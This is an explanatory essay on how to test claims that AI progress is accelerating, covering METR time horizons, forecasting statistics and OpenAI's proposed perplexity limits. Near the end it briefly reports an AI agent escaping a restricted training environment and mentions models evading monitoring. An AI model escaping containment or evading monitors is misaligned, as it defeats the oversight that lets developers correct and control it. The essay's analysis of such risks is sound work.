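The comparison with a rival model is easy to get wrong. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* planned to dismiss the change as a fluke unless two joined lines fitted the data better than one, but a commenter pointed out that two joined lines always fit better. The two models should instead be compared on data that was not used to fit them, as in Epoch AI's cross-validation.

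### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Few published claims about AI acceleration meet all seven requirements, but one in METR's first report on time horizons comes closer than most. It suggested that the doubling time might have fallen in 2024 from 7 months to between 3 and 5. *METR Time Horizons* calls this speculative because it rested on six data points, but it named a measure and a range. A doubling time of 3 to 5 months means growth of 5 to 16 times a year, compared with 3.3 times for 7 months. Later models could have contradicted the suggestion, but they gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, which is within METR's range.

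Another LessWrong post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, took the opposite view in 2025. It argued that if the boost from reinforcement learning stopped soon, the total effect would be a one-time gain of less than a year of progress. The claim specifies the kind of change and its maximum size. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and doubling every 7 months would have taken it to about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours, about 13 months ahead of that trend. But this does not refute the post, partly because METR changed its tasks and partly because the post gave no date for "soon".

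*Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* promises to drop its hypothesis if, within twelve months, a "competent" analyst's fit gives an exponent outside the range from 0 to 1 or shows no significant oscillations. Those conditions are exact, but the requirement that the analyst be "competent" is a weakness, because the paper names nobody and has no rule for two analysts who disagree. If nobody does the work, the promise expires without a test.

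Anthropic's threshold matters more, because a safety policy depends on it. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. The difficulty is deciding which period sets the baseline. If the pace of progress doubled in 2024 and again in late 2025, it is now four times that of 2023 but only twice that of early 2025. Descriptions of METR's October assessment already differ on which periods it compared. Cotra says it compared the latest year with the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. There would be less room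 for disagreement if the policy had stated the baseline as a number of points a year on a named version of the index.

Some predictions can't fail. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. That may be a useful warning, but Pachocki will not have been wrong if no burst comes in 2027, or in 2030.

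### Limiting the analyst's freedom

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for an analysis before the data exist, ideally with the computer code. Analysts can still explore the data in other ways, but readers can see which results were planned. Preregistration does little for research on old elections, since everyone who studies them already knows about 1932, but it suits AI better because new models arrive every few months. Epoch AI did part of this when it chose its six-month forecasting period before comparing curves, although the scores already existed.

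Secrecy makes preregistration harder. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company could still commit to a secret prediction by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can later check against the full document. It would also have to list all its hashes in one place. Otherwise it could register ten predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

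Preregistration fixes one analysis, but often several are reasonable. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Epoch AI's four measures, four ways of preparing the data and five forecasting periods already make 80 combinations. A multiverse analysis is most useful for showing which choice changes the answer. For example, whether the presidential vote shows a discontinuity in 1896 depends on whether the analysis includes the 1912 election.

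The combinations reuse the same models and many of the same tests, so their results are not independent. If 60 of 80 show an acceleration, that does not make the probability of an acceleration 75 per cent. The combinations may also share a flaw, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests the ECI and time horizons might for 2024. Adding more combinations of those two measures would not remove it.

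### Scoring forecasts

Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome can't refute a probability of 70 per cent. A scoring rule instead gives each forecast a penalty based on its probability and the outcome. Under the Brier rule for yes-or-no questions, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

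Forecasters minimise their expected penalty under this rule by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes 70 per cent and says so, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 50 per cent raises it to 0.25, and saying 100 per cent raises it to 0.30. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is −log *p* for the probability *p* given to what actually happened, also makes stating one's true belief the best strategy, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite.

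Scoring rules work best over many questions. If one person gives a takeoff by 2030 a 90 per cent chance, another gives it 60 per cent, and it happens, the first has done better, but the evidence in their favour is only 1.5 to 1. A takeoff can happen only once, so forecasters should also predict things that would come earlier, such as revenue, benchmark scores and the share of research that AI does. *AI 2027* made many such predictions, which is why its authors could grade it before 2027.

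### What ten points can show

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. With five measurements before a known date and five after it, an ordinary t-test at the 5 per cent level detects a level jump as large as the measurements' standard deviation only 29 per cent of the time. It detects a jump twice that size 79 per cent of the time. Detecting the smaller jump 80 per cent of the time would take about 34 measurements.

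Changes of slope can be even harder to detect. Suppose that a new record-setting model appears every three months, and that the doubling time of the time horizon falls from 7 months to 3.5 halfway through a series of ten models. Suppose also that random error usually stays within a factor of two in either direction (a standard deviation of half a doubling). A test for a change of slope at the correct date will detect it only about 38 per cent of the time. An analyst who has to search for the date needs stronger evidence, and so will detect the change even less often.

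Low power also means that statistically significant estimates will usually exaggerate the bend. The true change in this example is 0.43 extra doublings a quarter, but with that much noise an estimate has to reach about 0.53 to be significant. Anyone who plans a test should calculate its power first. A finding of "no significant acceleration" in a series of ten models should count as evidence of steady progress only if the test could have detected an acceleration.

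### A constructed forecast

The forecast below is invented, but it starts from real figures. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public time horizon at 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon will be about 270 hours in November 2027. If growth returns to METR's older doubling time of 7 months, it will be about 89 hours.

The measure is the longest time horizon of any public model on METR's November 2026 tasks. To allow for error, each prediction ranges from half to twice its central value, or 136 to 544 hours for continuity and 44 to 177 hours for the slower pace. A level jump requires one new model to have a time horizon at least four times the value on the 3.6-month line, and the previous record to have been close to that line.

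| Best horizon in November 2027 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Under 136 hours | Slowdown |
| 136 to 177 hours | Undecided |
| 177 to 544 hours | Continuity |
| 544 to 1,088 hours | Faster than forecast, but too little to count as a jump |
| Over 1,088 hours | Possible jump, depending on later models |

If the result is undecided, the forecaster should wait until February 2028, when the two ranges stop overlapping. A possible jump takes longer to confirm. Suppose the horizon reaches 1,088 hours in November 2027. If this was a level jump, the old doubling time of 3.6 months should resume. If growth has instead sped up lastingly, the doubling time should stay at 2.25 months, the rate implied by steady growth from 27 hours to 1,088. The two predictions differ by only a factor of two after six more months and by a factor of four after a year, so the forecaster would make the final decision in November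 2028.

The forecast should also state the size of the assumed error, because the interpretation of a result depends heavily on it. A result of 200 hours, for example, looks like continuity. If errors exceed a factor of two only about 5 per cent of the time, that result is about 11 times as likely under the 3.6-month doubling as under the 7-month one. If errors that large are common, with a factor of two being a single standard deviation, the result is less than twice as likely under the 3.6-month doubling.

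METR may well change its tasks again before the forecast comes due. The forecaster could then convert scores between the old and new tasks if METR has tested, say, at least five models on both. If it hasn't, the forecaster should cancel the question rather than choose a conversion that gives a preferred answer.

A model might also complete nearly all the longest tasks, in which case its score would be only a minimum, such as "more than 300 hours". That could rule out the slowdown but not establish a jump. Longer tasks would solve this, but timing three people on each of twenty 270-hour tasks would take 16,200 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. METR would probably have to rely more on estimates of task length, and the error would grow.

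### When the measure becomes a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure for deciding when developers should stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wrote an essay asking rival developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor their models.

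Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI published its logarithm, which applies the logarithmic scoring rule to every token and averages the results. Each token's score is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

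These scores immediately led to a new claim of discontinuity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models and puts the break in February 2026. The score fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, about 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that this model scored better still, which is some evidence that the fall is continuing.

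A change this large is much easier to detect than a doubling, so the main doubts are about the measurement. The scores come from a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits that the set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz says the scores may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

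The ECI accelerated in 2024, but perplexity did not. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on perplexity as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Both results could be correct, because perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, while the ECI also reflects the reinforcement learning that follows.

The new claim can at least be tested. If the best score is now about 0.8, the faster pace implies about 0.64 in a year, while a one-time jump followed by the old pace implies about 0.78. But if developers adopt and obey a limit of 0.75, the score will stop there whatever would otherwise have happened, and the test will end.

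Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the details. The first drawback is that the measure misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its reasoning model o3, but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica compares o3 with GPT-4o, which predicts text about as well but scores 127. At roughly 15 points a year, the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress that perplexity does not show.

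Kaplan also argued that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the score got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. An honest developer might also change its training in a way that makes the score hard to interpret.

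Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' abilities after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make the limits harder to evade in any single way, but developers would also need a rule for when the measures conflict, because otherwise each company could follow whichever one allowed it to continue.

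A limit could even create a discontinuity. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers would keep discovering better methods that the limit prevented them from using. If the limit were then relaxed, or a company broke it, abilities could rise very quickly towards the old trend. A chart would show a flat stretch and then a leap, which someone who did not know about the limit could easily mistake for an intelligence explosion. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, especially if developers also restricted the search for better methods.

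### Evidence for belief and evidence for precaution

The constructed forecast could not confirm a jump until November 2028. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown a hundredfold by then. A developer or a government may not be able to wait that long.

Whether to believe a claim depends on how probable it is, but whether to take a precaution also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that a pause does 1 unit of harm and, if a dangerous acceleration is under way, prevents 20 units. The pause is then worth taking whenever the probability of such an acceleration is above 5 per cent. Now suppose we start with even odds and run the ten-model test for a change of slope, which detects a real doubling 38 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the test finds no change, the probability falls only to about 39 per cent,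 which is too low to believe the claim but nearly eight times what is needed to justify the pause.

With this reasoning, anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough harm. Precautions therefore need conditions, including what triggers them, who checks, and what evidence would end them. OpenAI's proposal does not have these conditions yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed it on 30 November without saying where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if a developer did not.

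How much a precaution disadvantages a developer also depends on who else takes it. Constantin reports that an AI agent's escape from a restricted training environment led OpenAI to stop training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, which the company says had "a real competitive cost". The escape was a good reason to stop and check the safeguards, even though one escape is almost no evidence about whether progress is accelerating. If other developers had agreed to do the same after a similar incident, stopping would have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage.

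Anthropic's threshold makes more sense as a trigger for precautions than as a scientific claim. METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, is too wide to establish that progress has doubled. But the policy requires only that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. A best estimate of two is a strong reason to act as though the threshold has been crossed.
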